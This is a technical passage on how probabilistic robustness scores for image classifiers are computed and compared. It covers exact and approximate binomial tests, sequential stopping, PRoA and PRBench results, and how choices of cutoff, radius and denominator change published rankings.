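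Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, argue for controlling the false-pass share instead of the false-positive rate. In their experiments, randomized smoothing takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image. Their substitute, a proxy certificate, runs the network once on a noisy copy of the image and approves the image's label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold. (Finding the label takes another 50 runs in the main version.) A false pass occurs when an attacker's perturbation has changed the label and the proxy approves it anyway. They use a few hundred unlabelled images to set the threshold so that false passes make up at most a chosen share of all inputs, on average.

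They considered limiting the false-positive rate but rejected the idea because that rate divides the false approvals by the number of non-robust inputs. When a classifier is nearly always robust, that number is small and the rate is unstable. Suppose a calibration set of 500 images contains ten non-robust ones. One more false approval raises the estimated false-positive rate by ten percentage points but the false-pass share by only 0.2 percentage points.

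This is a good argument for their method, which has to learn a threshold from a sample of inputs. It is a weaker argument against the binomial test, where α comes from a formula applied to each image separately and does not depend on how many others are robust. The false-pass share is still the better guide to a published score, because it measures how many points false positives added.

Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the three rates can differ for the same proxy. The images were unperturbed, and an approval counted as false if the computationally intensive certificate did not cover the image. At a Euclidean radius of 0.12, false approvals made up 2.80% of all images and 5.95% of approved images, averaged over 500 random choices of calibration set. That certificate left about 29% of images uncovered, so the proxy approved nearly 10% of those.

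The rates also differ from each other within a class. False approvals made up nearly the same share of the cat images (2.75%) and the ship images (2.51%). But the proxy approved 23% of the cats and 66% of the ships, so 12.0% of the approved cats were false approvals, compared with 3.8% of the approved ships. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that their guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each class.

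The proxy approved more images when the limit on false approvals was higher. In a single run at the same radius, it approved 29.6% of images with a limit of 2%, 47.3% with a limit of 5% and 59.8% with a limit of 10%. The measured share of false approvals rose from 0.5% to 5.6%, so only about five of the 30 extra percentage points were false approvals. At a radius of zero, with a limit of 10%, the proxy approved 82.3% of images, slightly more than the 81.0% that the compute-intensive certificate covered. However, false approvals made up 9.6% of all images, and subtracting them leaves the proxy at 72.7%.

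### What a small α or κ costs

If the test permits no errors, an image just above the tolerance passes with probability of at most (1 − κ)ⁿ. Setting this to be no more than α gives the smallest number of draws with which any image can pass:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − κ)

Cohen and colleagues use the same formula to set a lower limit on a label's probability. When all n draws return that label, the limit is α^(1/n).

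| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.1 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| κ = 0.01 | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| κ = 0.001 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Making α a hundred times smaller triples the number of draws, n, at any tolerance in the table, whereas making κ a hundred times smaller multiplies n by more than 100. For small κ, n is roughly ln(1/α) / κ, so it grows in proportion to 1/κ but only with the logarithm of 1/α.

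The published scores at κ = 0.01 use too few draws for any image to pass the test at α = 0.05. Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image, so even a classifier that never errs has a p-value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Every classifier would therefore score zero under the test.

For a test set of 10,000 images, κ = 0.01 and α = 0.001 require at least 6.88 million runs of the classifier. At κ = 0.001 the number is about 69 million. Cohen and colleagues used far more, with 100,000 draws per image at α = 0.001. If none of those draws is an error, the failure probability is at most about 0.007%. Each CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on one graphics card, or almost 42 hours for the whole test set. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, each image took 110 seconds, and they tested only 500.

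The minimum number of draws has a hidden cost, because it leaves robust images with a poor chance of passing. An image with failure probability p(x) produces no errors in that many draws with a probability of roughly

α^(p(x)/κ)

An image whose failure rate is half the tolerance passes about 32% of the time at α = 0.1 and about 3% of the time at α = 0.001. Even an image whose failure rate is a tenth of the tolerance passes only about half the time at α = 0.001. A small α therefore requires few extra samples to make passing possible, but more to make robust images pass reliably.

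With more draws, the test is more likely to pass images whose failure probability is below κ and less likely to pass those above it. At κ = α = 0.1, an image with a failure probability of 0.05 has a 32% chance of passing if the test allows no errors in 22 draws, and a 62% chance if it allows up to five in 100. For an image with a failure probability of 0.11, the same change lowers the chance from 7.7% to 3.0%. The evaluator chooses separately how many draws to use and whether to stop early or use an approximate interval.

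An image that does not pass may therefore still be robust. Mu and Lim describe a companion test that looks for evidence that the failure probability is above κ. With 22 draws and κ = α = 0.1, an image with no errors passes the original test, and the companion test shows that an image with five or more errors is over the tolerance at the same significance level. With one to four errors, neither test is conclusive. The score groups these undecided images with those shown to be over the tolerance, although the evidence against them is much weaker.

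### Many tests on one test set

The false-positive rate applies to one image at a time, so an evaluator who tests 10,000 images at α = 0.05 cannot be 95% confident that all 10,000 verdicts are right. The rate also does not limit how often robust images do not pass.

Suppose 2,000 of the images lie just above the tolerance and each passes with probability 0.05. On average, 100 of them pass. If the draws are independent, 14 such images are enough to make the chance of at least one false pass greater than one half. At α = 0.001, the 2,000 images produce two false passes on average, and the chance of at least one is 86%.

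The evaluator can limit the chance of any false pass by dividing the permitted error among the tests. If each of 10,000 tests uses α = 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, the chance that even one non-robust image passes is at most 5%. This follows from the union bound, by which the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. In a version of their method that draws many noisy copies of each calibration image, Zargarbashi and colleagues likewise divide a fixed total error level for the calibration set equally among its images.

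The minimum number of draws depends on α only through its logarithm, so it grows much more slowly than α shrinks. At κ = 0.01, the correction divides α = 0.05 by 10,000 but raises the minimum only about fourfold, from 299 draws per image to 1,215. The larger drawback is that robust images fail the test more often. With the minimum number of draws, an image with a failure probability of 0.001 passes 74% of the time without the correction and 30% with it.

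The correction is more worthwhile for a list of passing inputs than for a score. A manufacturer that relies on every road sign in such a list has reason to worry about a single false pass, but a score is an average, so a few wrong verdicts barely change it. In the example with 2,000 images just above the tolerance, independent draws at α = 0.05 would usually produce between 80 and 120 false passes, which would add about one percentage point to the score. Cohen and colleagues call their test-set figure "approximate" because some of its certificates may be false, but they report that the difference is negligible when α is small.

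The range of 80 to 120 depends on drawing fresh perturbations for each image. Generating one batch of noise and adding it to every image saves time, and the average number of false passes stays within the limit. But an unusually harmless batch can cause many non-robust images to pass at once, so the count from a single evaluation may be much further from the average.

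## Sample size, estimator and stopping rule

Two evaluators can apply the same κ and α to the same classifier and still report scores 20 points apart. The table gives average scores for the ten-image classifier, whose true score at κ = 0.1 is 80%. The exact test uses α = 0.1, and the plug-in rule compares k/n directly with κ.

| Draws per image | Errors the exact test permits | Average score, exact test | Errors the plug-in rule permits | Average score, plug-in rule |
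|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 59% | 2 | 78% |
| 100 | 5 | 69% | 10 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 87 | 78% | 100 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 961 | 80% | 1,000 | 80% |

The exact test gives a low score with few draws because it misses many robust images. The plug-in rule comes closer to the true score here, partly because its errors offset each other. With 22 draws, it loses 3.4 points on robust images that do not pass and gains 1.5 points from the image with a failure probability of 0.2, which passes 15% of the time. The errors may not offset each other as well for other classifiers.

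### The plug-in rule

According to Mu and Lim, Robey and colleagues used the plug-in rule, which compares the observed rate directly with the tolerance, with 100 draws per image. The appendix by Robey and colleagues confirms this number for MNIST but gives none for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN scores. Their main text gives 100 draws for the mean perturbed accuracy, so 100 is a reasonable assumption for those scores too. Zhang and colleagues also use the plug-in rule in PRBench.

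With 100 draws and κ = 0.01, an image passes if it produces at most one error. An image with a failure probability of 2%, twice the tolerance, passes 40% of the time, and one with 3% passes 19% of the time. An image with a failure probability of 0.5% is rejected 9% of the time. The score is therefore the share of images with at most one error in 100 draws, and it approaches the share with p(x) ≤ 0.01 only as the number of draws grows. With 1,000 draws, the image at 2% passes only about 1% of the time.

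The rule is also sensitive to the exact number of draws. At κ = 0.01, an evaluator who draws 100 perturbations permits one error, but one who draws 99 permits none, because one error in 99 is a rate of 1.01%. For the ten-image classifier, whose true score at this tolerance is 50%, the average plug-in score is 43% with 99 draws and 51% with 100.

With a single draw per image, κ has no effect as long as it is below 1. An image passes if the classifier gets that one perturbation right, which happens with probability 1 − p(x), so the average score equals the mean perturbed accuracy. For the ten-image classifier, that is 90.4%.

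The variance of the plug-in estimate, p(1 − p)/n, is smallest when the true probability p is near 0 or 1. Mu and Lim object that the variance is high, especially in small samples or at these extremes, but the difficulty near 0 is that the error is large relative to p. With 100 draws, the standard error at p = 0.01 is about one percentage point, which is as large as p.

Averaging over a test set hides most of this error. With 10,000 images and independent draws, the score's standard deviation from the random perturbations is at most half a percentage point. A second evaluation with the same number of draws per image will therefore give almost the same score, even though many individual verdicts change, so it cannot reveal the bias caused by the small sample per image.

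### Exact and approximate limits

The exact test's Clopper-Pearson limit requires solving a binomial equation, and several approximations avoid this. The simplest treats the error rate as normally distributed:

upper limit = k/n + z · √[ (k/n)(1 − k/n) / n ]

For a one-sided 95% limit, z is 1.645. If the sample has no errors, the estimated spread and the limit are both zero, even after a single draw, so the image passes at every κ.

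The Agresti-Coull method adds z²/2 errors and z² draws to the data (about 1.35 and 2.7 at this level), then applies the normal formula. The added errors keep the estimated spread above zero. The related Wilson method computes the spread from the failure probability under test instead of the observed rate.

Chen and colleagues warned that confidence limits based on the normal approximation can fall well short of their stated confidence for rare events, even with very large samples. They noted that violations of a robustness requirement are usually rare. They found the exact limits too slow to compute thousands of times, so they derived an explicit formula guaranteed to be at least as cautious. The table compares the five methods for 100 draws at 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that an image just over the tolerance passes, which should be at most 5%.

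| Method | Upper limit after no errors | Errors permitted at κ = 0.1 | False-positive rate just over κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.95% | 4 | 2.4% |
| Explicit formula | 3.89% | 3 | 0.8% |
| Agresti-Coull | 3.17% | 4 | 2.4% |
| Wilson | 2.63% | 5 | 5.8% |
| Simple normal | 0% | 6 | 11.7% |

The simple normal limit more than doubles the false-positive rate. Agresti-Coull allows as many errors as the exact method in this case, and its limit is slightly more conservative when there are no errors. It has no general guarantee, but it is a much better approximation than the simple normal formula.

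### An example with the wrong limit

Mu and Lim recommend the exact test over Agresti-Coull. They support this with the first section's example of two errors in 30 draws at κ = 0.01, which the exact test does not pass. According to the preprint of their paper, Agresti-Coull does pass it because its lower limit of 0.0153 is above κ.

The arithmetic is right, but a lower limit above κ is evidence that the failure probability is too high. An image passes only if the upper limit is at or below κ. The Agresti-Coull upper limit is about 0.19 and the exact one is about 0.195, so the image fails by a wide margin under both methods.

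The mistake is easier to see in extreme cases. If the classifier errs on all 30 draws, the Agresti-Coull lower limit is about 0.90, so the printed rule would pass the image. If it makes no errors, the lower limit is below zero and the image would not pass.

The two methods also agree when the evaluator uses the lower limits correctly, to look for evidence that the image is over the tolerance. The exact lower limit is about 0.012. Both this and the Agresti-Coull lower limit are above 0.01, so with either method the evaluator would conclude at the 5% level that the image is not robust. This example gives no reason to prefer one method, though the exact test still has the advantage of a guaranteed error rate.

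PRoA, the assessment method by Zhang and colleagues, bases its verdicts on a bound they chose because it lets the evaluator decide during sampling when to stop. Mu and Lim write that PRoA uses the Agresti-Coull interval, but Zhang and colleagues used that interval only as a baseline for comparison, and the formula they printed under that name is the one for the Wilson interval.

### Stopping at the first pass

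The number of draws an image needs depends on how far its failure probability is from κ, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. By the usual normal approximation with κ = α = 0.1, an image with a failure probability of 0.05 needs about 180 draws to pass 90% of the time, one at 0.08 needs about 1,340, and one at 0.09 needs about 5,640. Using one large sample size for every image therefore wastes draws on images far from κ, and an evaluator may be tempted to keep drawing until the result is clear.

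Chen and colleagues did this for control systems. After each simulated system they recomputed the 99% confidence limits and stopped as soon as the required success rate lay outside them. In one example, at least 99.9% of the possible variations in a system had to meet the requirement. For large variations, four violations in 65 simulations were enough to reject. For variations half as large, the procedure accepted after 7,060 simulations without a violation. (With exact limits it could have stopped after 5,296.)

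But the recomputed limits are valid only for one sample size chosen beforehand, and each additional check gives an image over the tolerance another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an evaluator applies the exact test after every draw at κ = α = 0.1 and stops at the first pass. The image gets a new chance to pass only when the number of permitted errors increases. The table shows this for an image with a failure probability of 0.11.

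| Draws | Errors permitted | Chance of passing a single test at this size | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 38 | 1 | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| 52 | 2 | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| 65 | 3 | 6.3% | 14.6% |
| 78 | 4 | 6.0% | 15.7% |
| 91 | 5 | 5.6% | 16.6% |

Each test has a false-positive rate below 10%, but the procedure as a whole passes the image 16.6% of the time within 100 draws. An image barely over the tolerance passes 22.9% of the time. With no limit on the number of draws, the pass rate can get arbitrarily close to 100%, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the deviation of a running average, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed level.

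Chen and colleagues made no correction for repeated checks. They simulated their procedure 100 times at each of several true success rates, with a nominal error level of 1%, and it gave the right answer every time. But 100 runs without a mistake only rule out error rates above 2.95% at 95% confidence, by the Clopper-Pearson limit in the table above. Their cautious formula offsets part of the inflation in the error rate, but they did not prove that it offsets all of it.

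### How PRoA controls the error level

PRoA starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed rate can be from the true one. For a sample size n fixed in advance, the difference is at most √[ln(2/δ) / 2n] with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is PRoA's error level. Zhang and colleagues replaced this margin with a wider one from earlier work on sequential decisions:

ε(δ, n) = √{ [ 0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8 ] / n }

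Here ε is the margin of error, not the perturbation radius. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate stays within ε of the true rate at every sample size at once. The evaluator can therefore check after each draw and stop as soon as the result is clear. The double-logarithm term widens the margin to account for these repeated checks, but it grows slowly, from 2.3 at 100 draws to 2.7 at 10,000.

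For each image, PRoA proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the classifier on the original image and computes d, half the gap between the two largest class probabilities.
2. It applies a batch of random transformations and counts a failure whenever the probability of any class changes by d or more.
3. It adds the results to those from earlier batches and computes the failure rate and the margin ε.
4. If the failure rate plus ε is at most the tolerance κ (PRoA's τ), the verdict is that robustness holds. If the failure rate minus ε is above κ, the verdict is that it does not hold.
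5. Otherwise it draws another batch. If it reaches a maximum number of draws without a decision, the verdict is that it cannot verify the image.

The failure count in step 2 is stricter than a count of wrong labels. The label cannot change unless some class probability changes by at least d, but a change that large can also leave the label the same. Suppose the classifier gives "ship" 60% and "car" 30% on the original image, so d is 15 points. If a rotation raises "ship" to 80%, PRoA counts a failure although the classifier has become more confident in the same answer. A verdict that the classifier is robust on an image therefore still holds if only wrong labels count as failures, but PRoA can also reject robustness for an image whose label hardly ever changes.

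Hoeffding's inequality also makes PRoA need many draws, because it allows for as much variance as a 50% failure rate would produce, and rates near zero produce much less. The next table gives the minimum number of draws needed for an image with no failures to pass at κ = 0.05.

| Error level | Exact test, sample size fixed in advance | PRoA |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 180 | 3,827 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 449 | 6,913 |
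| 10⁻³⁰ | 1,347 | 17,170 |

The minimum number of draws grows roughly with 1/κ² for PRoA and with 1/κ for the exact test, so the difference widens at stricter tolerances. At κ = 0.01 and an error level of 10⁻⁴, PRoA needs about 97,600 draws and the exact test needs 917. PRoA's repeated checks explain little of this difference. After 10,000 draws at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, its margin is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary Hoeffding margin for a fixed sample.

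A wide margin also makes the effective cutoff much stricter than κ. After those 10,000 draws, an image passes at κ = 0.05 only if its observed failure rate is at most about 0.8%, whereas the exact test would pass it at rates up to about 3.7%. PRoA can reject an image much faster, with 19 draws being enough if every draw is a failure.

### What PRoA reported

Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance of 5% throughout, which they described as widely accepted in practice. They tested each of three ResNet-18 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under seven kinds of change, including rotation, scaling, colour shifts and blur. One network had standard training, one had adversarial training, and one had perceptual adversarial training, which uses attacks limited by how different an image looks to a person.

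The error level had little influence on the scores. Between δ = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻³⁰, the largest fall in any of the 21 combinations was 3.8 points, from 67.1% to 63.3%, for the standard network under scaling. A few scores rose as δ shrank. Under changes of brightness and contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 35.7% at δ = 10⁻⁴ and 38.1% at δ = 10⁻¹⁵. A smaller δ makes passing harder on the same draws, so some other difference between the runs must have caused this increase.

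The maximum number of draws may be one such difference. Zhang and colleagues state a limit of 10,000 for one experiment, but under their formula no image can pass at δ = 10⁻³⁰ with so few draws. Up to 95.6% of images passed at that level, so those runs must have had a higher limit. Readers cannot reproduce the scores from κ and δ alone.

They also searched a grid of transformation settings for errors and counted the images with none, which approximates the score at zero tolerance. The score at a 5% tolerance should be at least as high. They criticised the Agresti-Coull baseline and SRC, an earlier sampling method they adapted to these transformations, for often scoring below the grid result. PRoA did better than SRC in nearly all cases, but at δ = 10⁻⁴ it still scored below the grid result in five of the 21 combinations. Under hue changes, for instance, the network with perceptual adversarial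 training had a grid result of 63.0% and a PRoA score of 57.9%. The grid can miss errors and so overstate robustness, but PRoA's strict failure count and wide margin both lower its score.

On ImageNet at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the three methods gave scores up to 17 points apart for the same network and the same kind of image change. The ranking of networks also depended on the method, as in these scores under hue changes.

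| Network | Agresti-Coull | SRC | PRoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 63% | 53% | 54% |
| ResNetV2-50 | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 48% | 55% | 57% |
| MobileNetV2 | 40% | 48% | 48% |

The Vision Transformer ranks first with Agresti-Coull but third with PRoA, nine points behind the ResNet. All three columns use the same κ and δ.

PRoA usually took longer than the other methods because its wide margin required more draws, but it was faster where most images clearly failed. For the ResNet, it averaged 7,930 draws and 20.5 seconds per image under changes of brightness and contrast. Under blur, where only 17% of images passed, it averaged 2,420 draws and 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.4 seconds for SRC and 14.2 for Agresti-Coull.

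### Images without a verdict

A method that can pass an image, reject it or leave it undecided needs a rule for scoring the undecided images. Zhang and colleagues published the counts for one case, a test of the standard network on 500 CIFAR-10 images under changes of brightness and contrast at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. PRoA passed 434 images, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided when it reached its limit of 10,000 draws. SRC passed 373, rejected 45 and left 82 undecided. Each method has three possible scores, because undecided images can be counted as passes, counted as failures or left out.

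| Treatment of undecided images | SRC | PRoA |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not robust | 74.6% | 86.8% |
| Leave out | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Count as robust | 91.0% | 89.6% |

PRoA's 12-point lead over SRC disappears if the evaluator excludes the undecided images, and SRC leads if they count as robust. Zhang and colleagues evidently counted them as not robust, because SRC scores between 75.5% and 76.2% in the main results for the same network and kind of change. The score Mu and Lim define also counts undecided images as not robust.

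SRC and PRoA disagreed on 68 of the 406 images for which both gave a conclusive result. Of these, 32 passed only with SRC and 36 only with PRoA. If both methods had tested the same condition and kept to an error level of one in ten billion, they should not have disagreed on any image. The most likely explanation is that they test different conditions, since PRoA counts changes in the class probabilities even when the label stays the same.

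Leaving out undecided images can inflate a score badly, because images near the tolerance are the hardest to decide. Suppose half the images in a test set never fail and the other half have a failure probability of 0.11, so the true score at κ = 0.1 is 50%. An evaluator who uses 22 draws per image and applies both the exact test and its companion from the previous section at α = 0.1 will, on average, pass about 54% of the images, show 4% to be over the tolerance and leave 42% undecided. Counting the undecided images as not robust gives a score of 54%, while leaving them out gives 93%.

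## Comparing scores from different papers

An engineer choosing a training method usually has to compare scores that different groups published under different settings. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues argued that these protocols are not comparable. They found four papers that proposed training methods for probabilistic robustness. Each used its own set of measures, and none compared its method with enough forms of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained and tested everything again under one protocol. The benchmark covers 229 networks, 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven image datasets, from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

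They drew 100 perturbations per test image. Using only correctly labelled images, they calculated the mean perturbed accuracy at four radii and the probabilistic robust accuracy at three cutoffs.

In most cases, adversarial training gave higher probabilistic scores than methods designed to improve probabilistic robustness, though those methods kept more of their clean accuracy. A hybrid method, AT-PR, scored slightly higher still on CIFAR-10. It runs several PGD attacks on each training image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. Each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training and three for training with random noise. Zhang and colleagues cautiously proposed a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

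The examples below use results for the ten ResNet-18 networks in the main CIFAR-10 table to show what happens when a reader compares mismatched scores.

### Different cutoffs

The noise-trained network scores higher than the standard network at every shared cutoff, by 2.74 points at κ = 0.1, 3.54 at κ = 0.05 and 5.08 at κ = 0.01. But if one paper had tested the standard network at κ = 0.1 and another had tested the noise-trained network at κ = 0.01, the published scores would be 95.04% and 94.90%, and a reader might conclude that standard training is at least as good.

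Such errors would be common. Ten networks make 45 pairs. If one network in each pair is tested at κ = 0.1 and the other at κ = 0.01, then in 24 pairs the one with the looser cutoff, 0.1, scores higher, whichever network that is. These include all 21 pairs among the seven networks trained on adversarial examples, which score from 98.55% to 99.13% at κ = 0.1 and from 97.85% to 98.24% at κ = 0.01. Each of the remaining 21 pairs matches one of these seven networks with the standard, noise-trained or CVaR-trained network, and the adversarially trained network scores higher at either cutoff.

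A reader can draw a safe conclusion from mismatched cutoffs in one direction only. Suppose network A, tested at the stricter cutoff κ₁, scores higher than network B at the looser cutoff κ₂. Because a score cannot fall as κ grows,

S_A(κ₂) ≥ S_A(κ₁) > S_B(κ₂) ≥ S_B(κ₁)

A therefore scores higher than B at both cutoffs and at every cutoff between them. For example, the PGD-trained network scores 98.01% at κ = 0.01 and the standard network scores 95.04% at κ = 0.1, which is enough to conclude that the PGD-trained network scores higher at both cutoffs. The argument requires exact scores, the same images and the same perturbation distribution. It doesn't apply to cutoffs below κ₁ or above κ₂.

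If the network tested at the looser cutoff has the higher score, the reader can't tell which network would score higher at the same cutoff. For example, the standard network scores higher at κ = 0.1 than the noise-trained one does at κ = 0.01, but it scores lower when both are tested at either cutoff. AT-PR at κ = 0.1 also scores higher than PGD at κ = 0.01, and it stays ahead when both are tested at either cutoff. A very large lead would still be some evidence that a network is better, if the reader knew how much scores usually fall from the looser cutoff to the stricter one. The largest fall among the ten networks is 5.22 points, but the standard ResNet-18 that Robey and colleagues trained fell by 7.18.

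When scores are computed from a sample, the stated κ may not show which paper used the stricter rule. With 100 draws, the exact test at κ = 0.1 and α = 0.001 allows at most one error, and so does comparing k/n directly with κ = 0.01. Two evaluators using these rules would get identical scores from the same data, although their cutoffs differ by a factor of ten.

When the number of draws is the same, the safe inference also works for average measured scores if the reader replaces κ with the number of permitted errors. It does not hold when the number of draws differs, because one rule can be stricter for some images and more lenient for others. For example, permitting no errors in 22 draws is stricter than permitting five in 100 for an image with a failure probability of 0.05, but more lenient for an image with a failure probability of 0.11.

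### Rankings that cross

Even when two papers use the same cutoff, the ranking of their methods can reverse at another cutoff. For example, PGD scores higher than TRADES at κ = 0.1 but lower at κ = 0.01. Whether this reversal is meaningful depends on how much the scores would change with another set of test images.

According to their clean accuracies, the PGD network labels about 8,383 of the 10,000 test images correctly and the TRADES network about 8,334. At κ = 0.1, about 80 of PGD's images and 93 of TRADES's do not pass. At κ = 0.01 the numbers are about 167 and 148. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

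√[ S_A(1 − S_A)/N_A + S_B(1 − S_B)/N_B ]

This is 0.16 points at κ = 0.1, where the networks differ by 0.17 points, and 0.21 points at κ = 0.01, where they differ by 0.21 points. Two equally robust networks would differ by at least this much on roughly 30% of test sets, so neither lead is convincing, and the change of leader between the two cutoffs is even less so.

The formula probably overstates the error, because both networks were tested on mostly the same images and are likely to fail on many of the same ones. A paired test would use the number of images on which only one network passes, which the published table does not give. The lead at κ = 0.01 would be significant at the 5% level only if PGD also failed on at least roughly 110 of the 148 images that TRADES failed on.

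PGD and TRADES swap in the same direction on the transformers DeiT-Small and ViT-Small, which have a different architecture, with leads of at most 0.11 points. PGD leads at both cutoffs on DeiT-Tiny, and TRADES leads at both on ViT-Large. The swap may reflect a real tendency, but it is too small and irregular to guide a choice between the methods. Retraining either network from a different random start could also change its score, and the standard error above does not include that variation.

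In Robey and colleagues' results, standard and PGD training swap ranks, with each leading by three points on one side of the swap. Those leads are far larger than the sampling error, at about six standard errors with 10,000 images in each total.

### Which images count

Suppose network A labels 95 of 100 images correctly and 90 of those pass, while network B labels 84 correctly and 83 of those pass. If the evaluator divides by the number of correctly labelled images, B scores higher, with 98.8% to A's 94.7%. If the evaluator divides by 100, A scores higher, with 90% to B's 83%. B can get the higher restricted score even if A passes on every image where B passes, because B mislabels the difficult images, which removes them from its total.

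These numbers are close to those of the PGD and standard networks in PRBench. Multiplying a restricted score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and on which it passes the robustness test.

| Training | Clean accuracy | κ = 0.1, correctly labelled images | κ = 0.1, all images | κ = 0.01, correctly labelled images | κ = 0.01, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
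| Standard | 94.85% | 95.04% | 90.1% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 97.78% | 92.1% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 96.63% | 86.9% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.13% | 85.6% | 98.24% | 84.8% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.05% | 83.0% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 98.88% | 82.4% | 98.22% | 81.9% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 98.55% | 72.9% | 97.85% | 72.4% |

ALP is adversarial training with a penalty on the distance between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. At κ = 0.1, its restricted score is 3.5 points higher than the standard network's, but its all-image score is 17 points lower. The noise-trained network has the highest all-image score at both cutoffs. The case for the bold hypothesis is therefore much weaker at this radius if the engineer wants correct answers on as many images as possible.

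The multiplication leaves out any image that a network mislabels at first but labels correctly on nearly all perturbed copies, so the all-image scores in the table are lower limits. PGD would match standard training at κ = 0.1 only if about 44% of the images it mislabels passed in this way, which is unlikely. But noise does sometimes correct a network's mistakes. On SVHN, a network that Robey and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM attack had a clean accuracy of 80.69% and a mean perturbed accuracy of 85.55%, so on average it must have correctly labelled at least a quarter of the perturbed copies of its misclassified images.

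Robey and colleagues' code includes images that the network misclassifies. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a possible inconsistency and say they corrected it. They argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is "robustly wrong", which isn't meaningful robustness. But Robey and colleagues compare each answer with the true label, so a consistently wrong answer counts as a failure and lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues also quote a 2024 paper by Li, Chen and Ho, which says that a wrongly classified sample should have a robustness of 0. This supports keeping the image in the total as a failure rather than removing it.

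A better argument for the restricted total is that it separates robustness from accuracy. Someone studying how often noise changes a correct answer would not want to count mistakes the network makes anyway. The restricted total leaves those mistakes out, although each network is then scored on its own set of images. Someone choosing a network would normally care about both kinds of mistake.

Zhang and colleagues probably calculated the generalization errors in their benchmark table over all images, unlike the scores beside them. The generalization error is the mean perturbed accuracy on training images minus that on test images. For PGD at radius 0.03, the error is 11.4 points and the restricted test accuracy is 99.63%, which would imply an impossible training accuracy of 111%. Over all images, the test accuracy is about 83.5%, which implies a plausible training accuracy of 94.9%.

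### The same methods in two papers

A reader can also convert in the other direction by dividing Robey and colleagues' all-image scores by clean accuracy. The result closely estimates the restricted score, but is slightly too high if any mislabelled images passed. Both groups used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of radius 8/255, so the converted scores should be similar. The table compares them at κ = 0.01.

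| Training | Robey and colleagues, all images | Robey and colleagues, divided by clean accuracy | Zhang and colleagues, correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.17% | 83.9% | 89.82% |
| Random noise | 79.19% | 84.1% | 94.90% |
| CVaR | 88.55% | 94.4% | 92.56% |
| PGD | 82.32% | 97.6% | 98.01% |
| TRADES | 78.65% | 97.8% | 98.22% |
| MART | 79.62% | 97.6% | 98.04% |

For the three adversarial methods, the published scores differ by 16 to 20 points between the papers, but the converted scores differ by less than half a point. Nearly all of the disagreement came from the choice of images. The converted scores for networks without adversarial training agree less well. Even the standard networks' scores are six points apart after conversion, although their clean accuracies differ by less than half a point.

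The two papers' scores differ most for the noise-trained networks, by almost 11 points. Robey and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images barely changed the score at κ = 0.01, while Zhang and colleagues found that it added five points. The two CVaR results are within two points of each other after conversion, so the groups' disagreement over whether CVaR beats random noise comes mainly from the noise-trained networks.

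The conversion also reverses the main ranking in the earlier paper, so each group's preferred kind of training loses its lead when scores use the other group's denominator. PRL, the CVaR method, scored highest when all images were counted. After division by clean accuracy, PRL scores 97.5% at κ = 0.1, while all five adversarial methods score between 98.6% and 98.8%. At κ = 0.01, all five lead PRL by more than three points.

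In a third comparison of CVaR and PGD, Mu and Lim calculated lower bounds on mean perturbed accuracy for six networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. CVaR came first at over 90.6%, and PGD was second at slightly above 80%. In PRBench, PGD has the higher mean perturbed accuracy at about the same radius, 99.63% against 98.67% for CVaR. Multiplying the PRBench figures by clean accuracy puts CVaR ahead again, at about 88.7% against 83.5% for PGD.

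The choice of images is thus enough to explain the different rankings, but the groups almost certainly also tested different networks trained with CVaR. Mu and Lim's lower bound is above the estimate of 88.7% and fits better with Robey and colleagues' network, whose mean perturbed accuracy was 93.77%. The CVaR network in PRBench also had an accuracy of 33.45% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 0.71% under a PGD attack for the original.

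### Radius and kind of noise

For the standard network, changing the radius matters far more than changing κ. The table gives the mean perturbed accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. They used uniform noise to train the noise-trained network.

| Training | Uniform, 0.03 | Uniform, 0.08 | Uniform, 0.1 | Uniform, 0.12 | Gaussian, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
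| Standard | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% | 30.60% |
| Random noise | 99.12% | 90.92% | 82.32% | 70.48% | 49.32% |
| PGD | 99.63% | 97.89% | 96.59% | 94.85% | 91.54% |

At radius 0.03, PGD leads standard training by two points. At 0.12, it leads by almost 48 points under uniform noise and 61 under Gaussian noise. The two methods would look nearly equivalent in a paper that reported results only for the smallest radius.

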